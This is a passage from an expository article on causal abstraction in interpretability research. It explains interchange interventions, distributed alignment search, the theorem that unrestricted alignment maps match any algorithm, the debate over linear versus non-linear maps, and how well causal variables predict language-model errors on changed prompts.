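| 0 | 1 | no | 0.01 | 1.99 |
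| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1.98 |

The printed sign makes only the last row wrong. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* has minus signs in the same place.

Researchers test the intermediate variables with an interchange intervention, the kind of swap described earlier for the network that adds three numbers. They run the network on one input, the base, but set some neurons to the values they take on another input, the source. For example, if the base is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 0, 0, 0, 1, the network answers "no" to both. Its first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) on the base and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the source. Copying the first two neurons from the source into the base run gives (0, 0, 0, 0), so *a* and *b* are both 0, the output is 0, and the answer changes to "yes".

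In the high-level model, the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. Copying B1 = 1 from the source makes the two variables equal, so this answer also changes to "yes". The agreement is good evidence because neither input gets a "yes" by itself. In general, for a base b and a source s, the test is:

answer of L on b with Π(X) set to its value on s = answer of H on b with X set to its value on s

The small network passes every test of this kind. Each half of the first hidden layer can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the layer is always in one of nine states, however values from different inputs are mixed. The output is 0 in the five states where B1 = B2, and 0.01 in the other four. The nine states cover the 16 ordinary runs, the 256 swaps of B1, the 256 swaps of B2, and the 4,096 ways of taking B1 from one source and B2 from another.

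The match can fail for values that no input produces. Suppose the first two neurons are both set to 5, on a base whose second pair is equal. Because the two values are equal, π sets B1 to 1, and the high-level answer is "yes". In the network, *a* is now 10 and *b* is 0, so the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "no". Geiger and colleagues leave π undefined for such values when they set up a test with interchange interventions.

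### A rival with the same length and the same answers

Consider a rival algorithm that checks whether x1 = x3, checks whether x2 = x4, and compares the results. It differs from the pairwise algorithm only in that x2 and x3 have changed places, so a language that spends equally many bits on each variable name gives both the same length. On inputs of 0 and 1 they also give the same answers, because both give "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. (A third value separates them. For 0, 1, 0, 2 the pairwise algorithm gives "yes", as does the network, and the rival gives "no".)

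Two inputs are enough to show that only the pairwise algorithm matches the network.

| Input | First hidden layer | x1 = x2 | x3 = x4 | x1 = x3 | x2 = x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | true | true | true | true |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | true | true | false | false |

The hidden layer has the same activations in both rows, but "x1 = x3" is true in one and false in the other. A function can't give two results for the same activations, so no function of this layer, however complicated, recovers the rival's variable. Later layers can't recover it either, because they depend only on this one.

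An interchange intervention leads to the same conclusion. With the upper row as the base and the lower row as the source, if the rival were right, copying the value of "x1 = x3" from the source would make it false while "x2 = x4" stayed true, and the answer would change to "no". In the network, whichever neurons the researcher picks already have the values copied into them, so the answer stays "yes".

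If the parity rule counts the ones as an intermediate step, it fails on the same two inputs, since their counts are 0 and 2. Causal matching therefore rules out two algorithms that give all the right answers. One is as short as the pairwise algorithm, and the other is shorter when written in English. Matching can rule them out because the hidden layer has discarded information that they need. If a layer keeps all the information in its input, some function of the layer will always yield "x1 = x3". The objection that unrestricted matching is empty starts from cases like that.

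### A search in language models

Training doesn't label a network's variables, so researchers have to search for them. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2021 with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm solves the task by comparing matching words, then the phrases they form, and so on up to the whole sentences. BERT, a language model the team trained further for this task, got 88.5% of a hard test right, while a simpler network, an LSTM, got 46.3%.

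The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did well because it had learned something like this algorithm. For each of 13 steps in the algorithm, they wrote a high-level model with that step as its only intermediate variable, and tried dozens of places in BERT where the step's result might be. They took 1,000 examples that BERT had labelled correctly and swapped activations between all one million ordered pairs. Then they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. They also required at least one swap to change the answer, since a set in which the answer never changed would show little.

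The best match was for the step that compares the objects of the two sentences, adjective and noun together. In BERT's fourth layer, 383 of the 1,000 examples formed such a set. The LSTM's set for the same step had only 7 examples. BERT's sets for the other 12 steps ranged from 55 to 214 examples.

So BERT did carry out part of the algorithm on part of the data, but which variable it computed is less certain. When the researchers added or removed words from the comparison, every variant did worse, some with only 88 examples. But a variant that also included the first sentence's subject noun reached 372, hardly different from 383.

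They compared these results with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a piece of information off a network's activations without intervening on them. Probes could read off the relation between the objects at nearly every place they tried, but swaps worked at only a few of them. The information was present in many places where BERT apparently didn't use it in the way the algorithm requires.

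### Variables spread across neurons

The 2021 method had two weaknesses. Researchers had to try candidate places one at a time, and they assumed that each variable had a set of neurons to itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives an example in which that assumption hides a perfect match. A network has to decide whether x1 and x2 are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold, in rounded numbers:

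h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs "yes" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sum is 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so the network is right on all four. The high-level model stores x1 in a variable V1 and x2 in a variable V2, then checks whether both are 1.

Suppose a researcher pairs V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. If the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 1, copying V1 from the source should change the answer to "yes". In the network, copying h1 from the source sets it to 0.60 and leaves h2 at 0.94. They sum to 1.54, so the network still answers "no", and the match fails.

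The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. Four inputs give 16 combinations of base and source, and this is the only one that fails for swaps of V1, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. If a test takes values from k sources at once, n inputs give n^(k+1) combinations, so researchers test only a sample in larger tasks.

The failure comes from looking at the neurons one at a time. Rotating the axes of the (h1, h2) plane by 20 degrees gives the new coordinates 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2, which equals x1, and 0.94·h2 − 0.34·h1, which equals x2. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which corresponds to h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the answer is "yes". All 16 combinations now succeed, so the IIA is 100%.

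Geiger and colleagues call a re-description like this a translation. A translation τ is an invertible function, so it loses no information about the network and only changes which quantities count as variables. If F is the rule that computes the neurons' values, the translated rule is τ(F(τ⁻¹(v))). It converts the new variables v back into neuron values, applies the old rule, and converts the result into the new variables. In their 2025 paper, they say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation from a suitable class.

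When the function applies to a network's activations and serves to pair parts of them with high-level variables, it is an alignment map. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.) For an alignment map R, a swap works like this:

new activations = R⁻¹(the part of R(base) to keep + the part of R(source) to copy)

Most researchers use rotations or other linear maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks encode concepts in directions, or linear subspaces, of their activation space. The idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in the 1980s.

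### Learning the rotation

In the example, anyone who sees the weights can work out the right rotation. For trained networks, *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from the results of swaps.

1. The researchers train a network and then freeze its weights. They write down an algorithm that might explain it, pick a layer, and decide how many dimensions each high-level variable gets.
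2. They put together many bases and sources, and use the algorithm to work out the answer that each swap should produce.
3. They carry out the swaps in the network, in rotated coordinates, and measure how far its outputs are from those answers.
4. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, changes the rotation slightly to reduce this error. The network and the algorithm stay as they are.
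5. After many rounds of the last two steps, the researchers compute the IIA of the rotation they have found.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the reverse procedure, in which researchers choose the alignment in advance and use the same swaps to train the network until it fits the algorithm. DAS lets them study a network that they can't or don't want to change, but they still have to choose the number of dimensions by trial. Its successor, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number, and its developers used it on the language model Alpaca. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS, in which any invertible function that gradient descent can learn can replace the rotation. This form sets aside one subspace for activity that plays no part in the task.

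### What DAS found in trained networks

The researchers first tested a three-layer network that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly, even for items that were not in its training data. They compared three algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair is equal. The second computes this only for the left pair and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores the first item and leaves everything else to the final step. The table gives the IIA for the first hidden layer. Since the answer is always "yes" or "no", guessing would score about 0.5.

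| Intermediate variables | DAS, best result | Best groups of neurons found by trial | Unrotated alignment closest to the one from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Equality of the left pair | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With rotation, the researchers found a perfect match for the pairwise method, while the algorithm that stores the first item did no better than guessing. Without rotation, they would have concluded that the network doesn't use the pairwise method. This resembles the result from the small network, except that nobody designed this network's weights. For the pairwise method, the IIA fell to at most 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, presumably because the network had by then combined the two comparisons.

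Some features of the experiment inflate the score. The researchers computed the IIA on the same examples they used to fit the rotation, and they report the best of three runs. The perfect score also came from giving each variable eight dimensions in a layer of 16 neurons, so that the two variables filled the whole layer. With one dimension each, the score was 0.88, still far above the 0.60 from the search by trial.

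A high score also doesn't show what the matching part of the network contains. It might hold the two items of a pair, with the comparison happening later. To check, the researchers looked for a second rotation, inside the subspace for the left pair, that would separate out the first item. The best IIA was 0.51, so the network apparently kept the result of the comparison and dropped the items.

The result for BERT was different. The version tested judges whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The high-level algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second (anything that is a taxi is a car) and another for whether the sentence contains "not", which reverses the answer. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, in BERT's ninth layer. But this time a second rotation could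 separate out the individual words with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace that seemed to hold "the first word implies the second" in fact held the two words. A perfect IIA therefore did not show whether the network had already computed the relation or only represented the words needed to compute it.

The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which got the equality task right only half the time. When the hidden layer was small, no rotation raised the IIA. When it was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, the IIA went up. The researchers take the experiment as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That is a fair reading of the small networks, but the large ones suggest that a good score means less when DAS has a larger hidden layer to search, even though it is limited to rotations.

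## The objection that unrestricted matching is empty

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that if all these functions are allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves the same task, whatever steps the algorithm takes. Researchers then can't learn anything from a causal match about how the network works.

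Their Theorem 1 concerns the kind of match that researchers test with interchange interventions, including swaps made after other swaps. It leaves out arbitrary values, such as the 5s that broke the match in the small equality network. Sutter and colleagues call a match of this kind an input-restricted distributed abstraction, so the theorem reads:

If a network N and an algorithm A satisfy assumptions 1 to 5, then A is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of N.

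1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No layer loses any information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it.
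4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron to itself, in an order that fits the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption that no information is lost, although it looks like the most doubtful assumption because ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the assumption still holds after training. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two inputs with the same activations. The theorem does not apply to the small equality network, because its first hidden layer loses information by producing the same activations for 0, 0, 0,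 0 as for 0, 0, 1, 1.

The assumption that every answer is reachable can fail in language models, whose last layer may be too narrow to make every word in a large vocabulary the most likely one. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

### How the proof builds the map

One example is a tiny network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons that copy them. The network outputs 1 if the first neuron is above 0.5, so its output always equals x1. A roundabout algorithm for the same task computes a variable D, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and then outputs 1 if D and x2 differ. This algorithm's output also always equals x1, but the network never compares its inputs.

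We can make the two match by numbering the inputs 1 to 4 in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The alignment map gives the activations for input 1 the new coordinates (1, 1), those for input 2 (2, 2), and so on. The first coordinate belongs to D and the second is spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first is enough to work out D.

A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. If the source is input 2 and the base is input 1, the result is (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so the map hasn't yet assigned it any activations. In the algorithm, D is 1 on the source and x2 is 0 on the base. These values differ, so the answer should be "yes". The map can therefore assign (2, 1) any unused activations that make the network answer "yes", such as (3, 0).

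| Source | Base | New coordinates after the swap | D from source | x2 from base | Answer needed | Activations assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | yes | (3, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | yes | (4, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | (4, 1) | 0 | 0 | no | (−1, 0) |

The other nine mixtures of two different inputs work the same way, and the IIA is then 100%.

The general proof does this layer by layer. The inputs are countable, so swaps can produce only countably many mixtures. If one setting of a layer gives a certain answer, all settings close enough to it give the same answer, and even a tiny region contains uncountably many points. The map therefore never runs out of suitable activations. The spare coordinate carries the base input's number forward, so later layers still have the information they need for the algorithm's later variables. Finally, the proof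 extends the map to all remaining activations so that it is invertible everywhere.

This argument assumes that activations have unlimited precision, which they don't have in a computer. Still, a layer of 768 neurons with 16 bits each has 2^12,288 possible settings, far more than any test uses.

The resulting map is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers to every possible swap, and the network only supplies activations for each answer. The match also doesn't give a variable a meaningful location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't show where a network represents each high-level variable, which is why constructive abstraction also pairs each variable with its own cluster. The proof meets that requirement, but every coordinate identifies the whole input, so D could just as well have been paired with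 the other coordinate.

### Which maps can be learned

The theorem proves only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They ran the DAS procedure with three kinds of alignment map. The first is the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks neurons for each variable one at a time. The second is a rotation, which DAS normally uses. The third is a reversible network, a neural network whose layers all have exact inverses. It can apply nonlinear transformations to the space of activations as well as rotations, and adding layers and neurons makes it more flexible.

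They started with hierarchical equality, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that got more than 99% of cases right. They trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on another 10,000. The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, the pairwise algorithm again matched the network well in the first layer but much less well in the third. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. So the earlier finding, that the network holds the two comparisons in its first layer and has combined them by the third, depends on allowing only rotations.

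Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test on a network with random weights, which can't do the task. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of more than 80% for the pairwise algorithm, far above chance. As they trained the network, simpler maps gradually caught up.

They got an even starker result with language models. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue texts like "Anna and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to" with the right name, here "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the name. The researchers tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and made the swaps in each model's middle layer. After training, only the two larger models could do the task.

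Reversible networks gave a perfect IIA for untrained models of all four sizes. They could also match the algorithm to the trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately. In the 410M model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

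The result varied somewhat between training runs. Five versions of the 410M model were trained from different random starts. One of them learned the task, but even a complex map failed on it, which the researchers attributed to poor training of the map. The test sentences were also new only as whole sentences, since they reused names from the training sentences, and the map for the untrained model failed when the names were new too.

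These learned maps can't be the tables from the proof, because a table doesn't work for swaps it doesn't contain, so they must encode a general rule. In an untrained network that rule can't come from the network. The map itself must compute the name order, or whether two items are equal, and then change the activations so that the network outputs the right answer.

Checking the network's ordinary accuracy exposes these particular cases. An untrained network gives wrong answers when nobody intervenes, so a correct algorithm can't be an exact abstraction of it, and the theorem doesn't apply to it either. IIA doesn't reflect these errors because it counts only swaps, so researchers should look at both measures, as reported by Sutter and colleagues.

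That check doesn't help when the network does solve the task, as another of their experiments shows. The input is three pairs of items, and p, q and r are the statements that the items in the first, second and third pairs are equal. The task is to decide whether at least one of "p and q" and "q and r" is true. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" and checks whether either is true. Another computes q and "p or r" and checks whether both are true. Both algorithms always give the same answer.

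The researchers used swaps to train one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's variables there, so this time they knew which algorithm each network contained. With rotations, the built-in algorithm got a perfect score in that layer, while the other algorithm scored only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With reversible networks in place of rotations, both algorithms scored about 100% in both trained networks, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm had been built in.

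Sutter and colleagues could not match one algorithm to the network, the one that stores only the first item in the equality task. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists if the network meets the assumptions, so they looked for the cause. Among 1.28 million inputs they found no two with the same activations, so the information about the first item was apparently still there, but in very small differences between activations. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed on one were about 0.015 apart.

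The reversible network apparently wasn't flexible enough to use such small differences. When the researchers trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55% even on the training swaps. So it could memorise a small table of the kind the proof describes, but not a large one.

Geiger and colleagues emphasise this difficulty. They write that the interventions were strikingly hard to identify and that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. This is right about the first-item algorithm but not about the other results:

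| Network and algorithm | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, trained network, both pairs compared | high in layer 1, much lower in layer 3 | nearly 100% in every layer |
| Equality, untrained network, both pairs compared | lower, rising with training | over 80% |
| Equality, trained network, first item stored | about 50% | about 50% |
| Name order, trained 410M model | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
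| Name order, untrained 410M model | lower, rising with training | 100% |
| Three pairs, the algorithm not built in | about 65% or 75% | nearly 100% |

The difficulty of learning the maps is therefore a weak defence of unrestricted matching. It did not prevent several of the matches that researchers would most want to rule out, and a larger reversible network might learn the map for the remaining one.

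### Rocks, programs and parts

Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to say what it means for a physical system to implement a program. On some early accounts, a system implements a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that they follow each other in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that almost anything would then implement any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different state every second. If a program goes through the states A, B, A, C, one can map the rock's first and third states to A, its second to B and its fourth to C, and the rock then counts as having run the program.

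David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a system implements a program only if each component of the program's state corresponds to a separate part of the system, and the causal relations between these parts mirror the program's rules. This match must hold even for states that the system never enters. The labels on the rock fail this test because they cover only a single history and don't identify separate parts of it.

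Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind, because it applies even when the causal requirements are met. Each variable in the matched algorithm has a separate part of the re-described layer, and the match holds for every combination of swaps. Chalmers's answer rules out the rock, but it doesn't help if one may define the parts afterwards with any invertible function. One then chooses the alignment map arbitrarily, instead of the labels on the states.

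The theorem is narrower than Putnam's and Searle's claims in one respect. It applies only to networks that already solve the task, so it doesn't cover a rock. An unrestricted match still requires the right outputs, but the claim about intermediate steps becomes empty, and causal matching was supposed to add that claim to a short description.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements all of these algorithms, because someone who knows the map could control the network exactly as each algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this sort is a good explanation, and they think an explanatory match should also help to predict new cases.

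One of their examples shows what this control can involve. A circuit computes whether the first two of four inputs are equal. Separately, it computes the final answer to the equality task from all four inputs in a single step and outputs it. No part of the circuit stores whether the last two inputs are equal, but this can be recovered from the two stored values, because the last two inputs are equal exactly when those values agree. Once the circuit is re-described this way, the pairwise algorithm matches it.

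Suppose an experimenter now wants to set "the first two are equal" to false. Changing the stored value isn't enough, because the output doesn't depend on it. The experimenter also has to replace the rule for the final answer with one that uses only the last two inputs. The output then changes as the pairwise algorithm predicts, but mainly because the experimenter has built part of that algorithm into the circuit. The experimenter has perfect control but learns very little about the original circuit. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a restriction on the map, even though the idea of causal control doesn't itself provide one.

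Philosophers have suggested restricting the matching, for example by allowing only "natural" parts or by starting from an independent theory of what a system's states represent. Geiger and colleagues point out that either restriction would need support from outside a purely interventionist account of explanation. In practice, interpretability researchers have relied on a mathematical restriction.

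### The same dispute about probes

These researchers had already argued about how powerful to make a probe, a classifier that reads information from a network's layers. If a layer preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe can extract anything computable from the input. It might, for example, recover a sentence's grammar from an untrained network by doing the grammatical analysis itself. But a very simple probe may miss information that the network uses.

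Researchers proposed several solutions. John Hewitt and Percy Liang compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels that it could only memorise. Tiago Pimentel, who later worked on the theorem, and his colleagues argued that the most accurate probe is the right one for measuring how much information a layer contains. They also suggested reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov counted the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises probes that are hard to fit. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the field never settled the question.

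A flexible alignment map, like a flexible probe, can compute a variable that the network doesn't. It can then produce the activations that lead to the required answer. Causal methods were supposed to avoid this problem, since a swap of activations that changes the answer seems to show that the network uses the information. Swaps were more selective than probes in the early BERT experiments, but those swaps copied activations directly, without an alignment map.

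Researchers could penalise such maps by their description length. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 free parameters, while the map in the proof needs an entry for every mixture of inputs. If researchers scored each account by the combined length of its map and algorithm, they would reject the roundabout account of the tiny network. However, they would still have to choose a language for describing maps and decide how many extra bits to accept for a gain in accuracy. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make that trade-off.

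### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. This works in the tiny network, because no linear map can make the roundabout algorithm match. With (0, 0) as the base, the algorithm requires the answer to become "yes" when the source is (0, 1) or (1, 0), and to stay "no" when it is (1, 1). Under a linear map, a swap changes the activations in proportion to the difference between source and base, and the changes from (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the change from (1, 1). If (0, 1) and (1, 0) each raise the first neuron from 0 to above 0.5, then (1, 1) must raise it to above 1, and the answer is "yes" when it should be "no".

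Another argument for linear maps is based on how networks compute. Each layer starts from weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can directly use a variable encoded along a direction in them. The next layer is less likely to use a variable that only a ten-layer network can extract. Neuroscientists often reason the same way about brain areas. This is a plausible rule of thumb but not a proof, because later layers could together extract the variable.

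The experiments give some further support. Rotations correctly identified the built-in algorithm in the task with three pairs, and in the 410M model their score rose as the model learned the task. But the researchers had trained the three-pair networks to store each variable in its own neurons, so a linear map was bound to find the variables. Sutter and colleagues say the 410M result makes them lean towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even rotations may partly learn the task.

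The long record of successful linear analyses is weaker evidence than it looks. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and other abilities, all of which assumed that any relevant variable would show up under a linear map. Such studies can show that many variables are linear, but not how many nonlinear ones the researchers missed.

Some networks store information in other ways. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Some of them stored which symbol occurred as a direction, and its position as the size of the activation along that direction. If the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line at very different scales, so rotating the axes can't separate them.

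In larger models the evidence is more disputed. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues count the circle as linear but multidimensional, because a rotation can still isolate the circle in two coordinates that researchers can swap together. Such findings show that not every concept has a single direction, but they do not rule out the use of rotations. Geiger and colleagues knew of no demonstration that a large pretrained language model represents a causal variable non-linearly.

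Researchers can conclude too early that a model represents something non-linearly because they have chosen the wrong variable. For example, researchers first found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Others later found a linear representation by looking for whether a square held the current player's piece or the opponent's, instead of whether the piece was black or white.

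The carried 1 in addition is a harder case. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report that rotations can't find a variable for whether the units digits add up to 10 or more. The model may store this variable non-linearly, or it may add in a way that doesn't need it. A failed linear search can't show which. A slightly more flexible linear map produces a match, but the researchers argue that it is spurious, and they prove that linear maps, including rotations, can produce spurious matches under certain conditions.

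The same uncertainty affects the third layer of the equality network, where rotations give low IIA and reversible networks give almost perfect IIA. The layer might still encode the two comparisons in a form that no rotation can separate. Or it might no longer encode them, and the reversible network might be recomputing them from what remains of the input, which would produce the same IIA.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss variables that a network uses, and unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't use. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. The advice is sensible, but it makes a successful match depend on an assumption about how the network stores information, which the match itself can't establish.

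## The view that a match explains when it predicts new cases

Geiger and colleagues answer the objection by separating implementation from explanation. They let any invertible map count for implementation, so a network may implement a great many algorithms. But they think showing that a network implements an algorithm explains little unless it also helps people predict what the network will do in new cases.

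They concede that anyone explaining a single fixed system, with a fixed list of inputs and outputs, could hardly ask for more than an unrestricted match. But they think researchers are almost never in that position, for three reasons.

Researchers see only a small part of what a system does. With 100 different items, the equality task has 100 million possible inputs, so a test with 10,000 of them covers 0.01%.

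Companies often train a finished language model further and would like to know in advance what the extra training will change.

Finally, most tasks are open-ended. A summarising test contains a limited number of texts, but the task extends beyond them. Researchers can easily find new examples on which a high-scoring system fails.

### A circuit that stores the final answer

The circuit described earlier, which stores the final answer instead of comparing the last two items, shows why control may not be enough. Its two stored values are D1, which is 1 if x1 = x2, and D2, which is 1 if the final answer is "yes". The pairwise algorithm stores B1 (whether x1 = x2) and B2 (whether x3 = x4).

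The following translation makes the two match:

B1 = D1

B2 = 1 if D1 = D2, and 0 otherwise

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 (the answer) | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| equal | unequal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unequal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| unequal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each combination of D1 and D2 goes with exactly one combination of B1 and B2, so the translation is invertible.

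On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs are equal and the answer is "yes". Suppose an experimenter sets B1 to 0 and leaves B2 at 1. According to the third row, D1 and D2 must then both be 0, so the answer becomes "no", as the pairwise algorithm predicts. The replacement rule mentioned earlier, which gives the right result on every input, makes D2 equal to 1 if x3 and x4 differ. (The published text sets D1 to 1 instead of 0, which contradicts the translation.)

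As with the roundabout algorithm for the tiny network, no linear map could produce this match. If the base has D1 = 1 and D2 = 1 and the source has D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, copying B1 must lower D2. If the base has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0 and the source has D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, copying B1 must raise D2. The difference between source and base is the same in both cases, so a linear map would change D2 by the same amount in each.

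But Geiger and colleagues want to justify rejecting the match without starting from a rule about maps. They imagine a child who has learned the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the pairwise algorithm, we should expect it to succeed with shapes and arrows too, because the child only has to pass the arrows to the comparison that used to receive the faces.

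A child who worked like the circuit would have no such comparison to reuse, because D2 depends on all four items at once. If that child learned D2 case by case, they would have to learn 16 new combinations of shapes and arrows. A child with a separate comparison for the second pair would have to learn at most four pairs of arrows. The two children should also make different mistakes. If the child with the separate comparison wrongly sees an up arrow and a down arrow as the same, the answer will be wrong whatever the shapes are. The child who works like the circuit could get that pair of arrows wrong with some shapes and right with others.

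These predictions rely on an assumption about learning. The circuit and the pairwise algorithm give the same answer for every combination of 0s and 1s. If a child treats "up" as 0 and "down" as 1 before any comparison begins, both methods solve every problem with arrows. Geiger and colleagues accept that, to make such predictions, researchers need to understand how the system learns as well as which algorithm it implements.

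### Names the map has never seen

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the task of continuing a text with the right name. They trained the maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with entirely different names.

The perfect match between the name-order algorithm and the untrained 410M model disappeared, even with complex maps, apparently because the map had learned a rule that worked only for names it had seen. In the fully trained model, the reversible network still gave a perfect match, and the rotation did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis.

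The test therefore separates a model that can do the task from one that can't, but measuring ordinary accuracy would have done the same. It doesn't help us choose between a rotation and a reversible network in the trained model, since both passed.

Another of their experiments is a bigger problem for the predictive view. In the task with three pairs of items, each item is a list of four random numbers, so practically every test item was new to the map. Reversible networks still matched the algorithm that the researchers had not built in. A match can therefore predict the results of swaps on new items and still describe the wrong algorithm. But the new items came from the same range of numbers as the old ones, so Geiger and colleagues could fairly ask for a harder test, closer to the change from faces to arrows.

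### Predicting a language model's mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested harder changes and asked whether knowing a model's causal variables helps predict when it will make mistakes. Geiger and colleagues cite this study as evidence for their view.

One of the five tasks is to say whether a price lies between two limits. The algorithm has one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit. The researchers used DAS to locate both variables in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary prompts. Then they changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

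Their best method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly. It copies a variable from the model's run on the new prompt into runs on ordinary prompts that the model gets right. If the answers change as the algorithm implies they should, the model has probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, so the method predicts a correct answer.

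The researchers compared this with two kinds of method that use no causal knowledge. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other uses a probe trained on past right and wrong answers to recognise mistakes, usually from the activations at the last word of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each cell gives the score on ordinary prompts, then on changed ones.

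| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within the limits? | lira sign | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Which name comes next? | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Which country is the city in? | all example cities from Suriname | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
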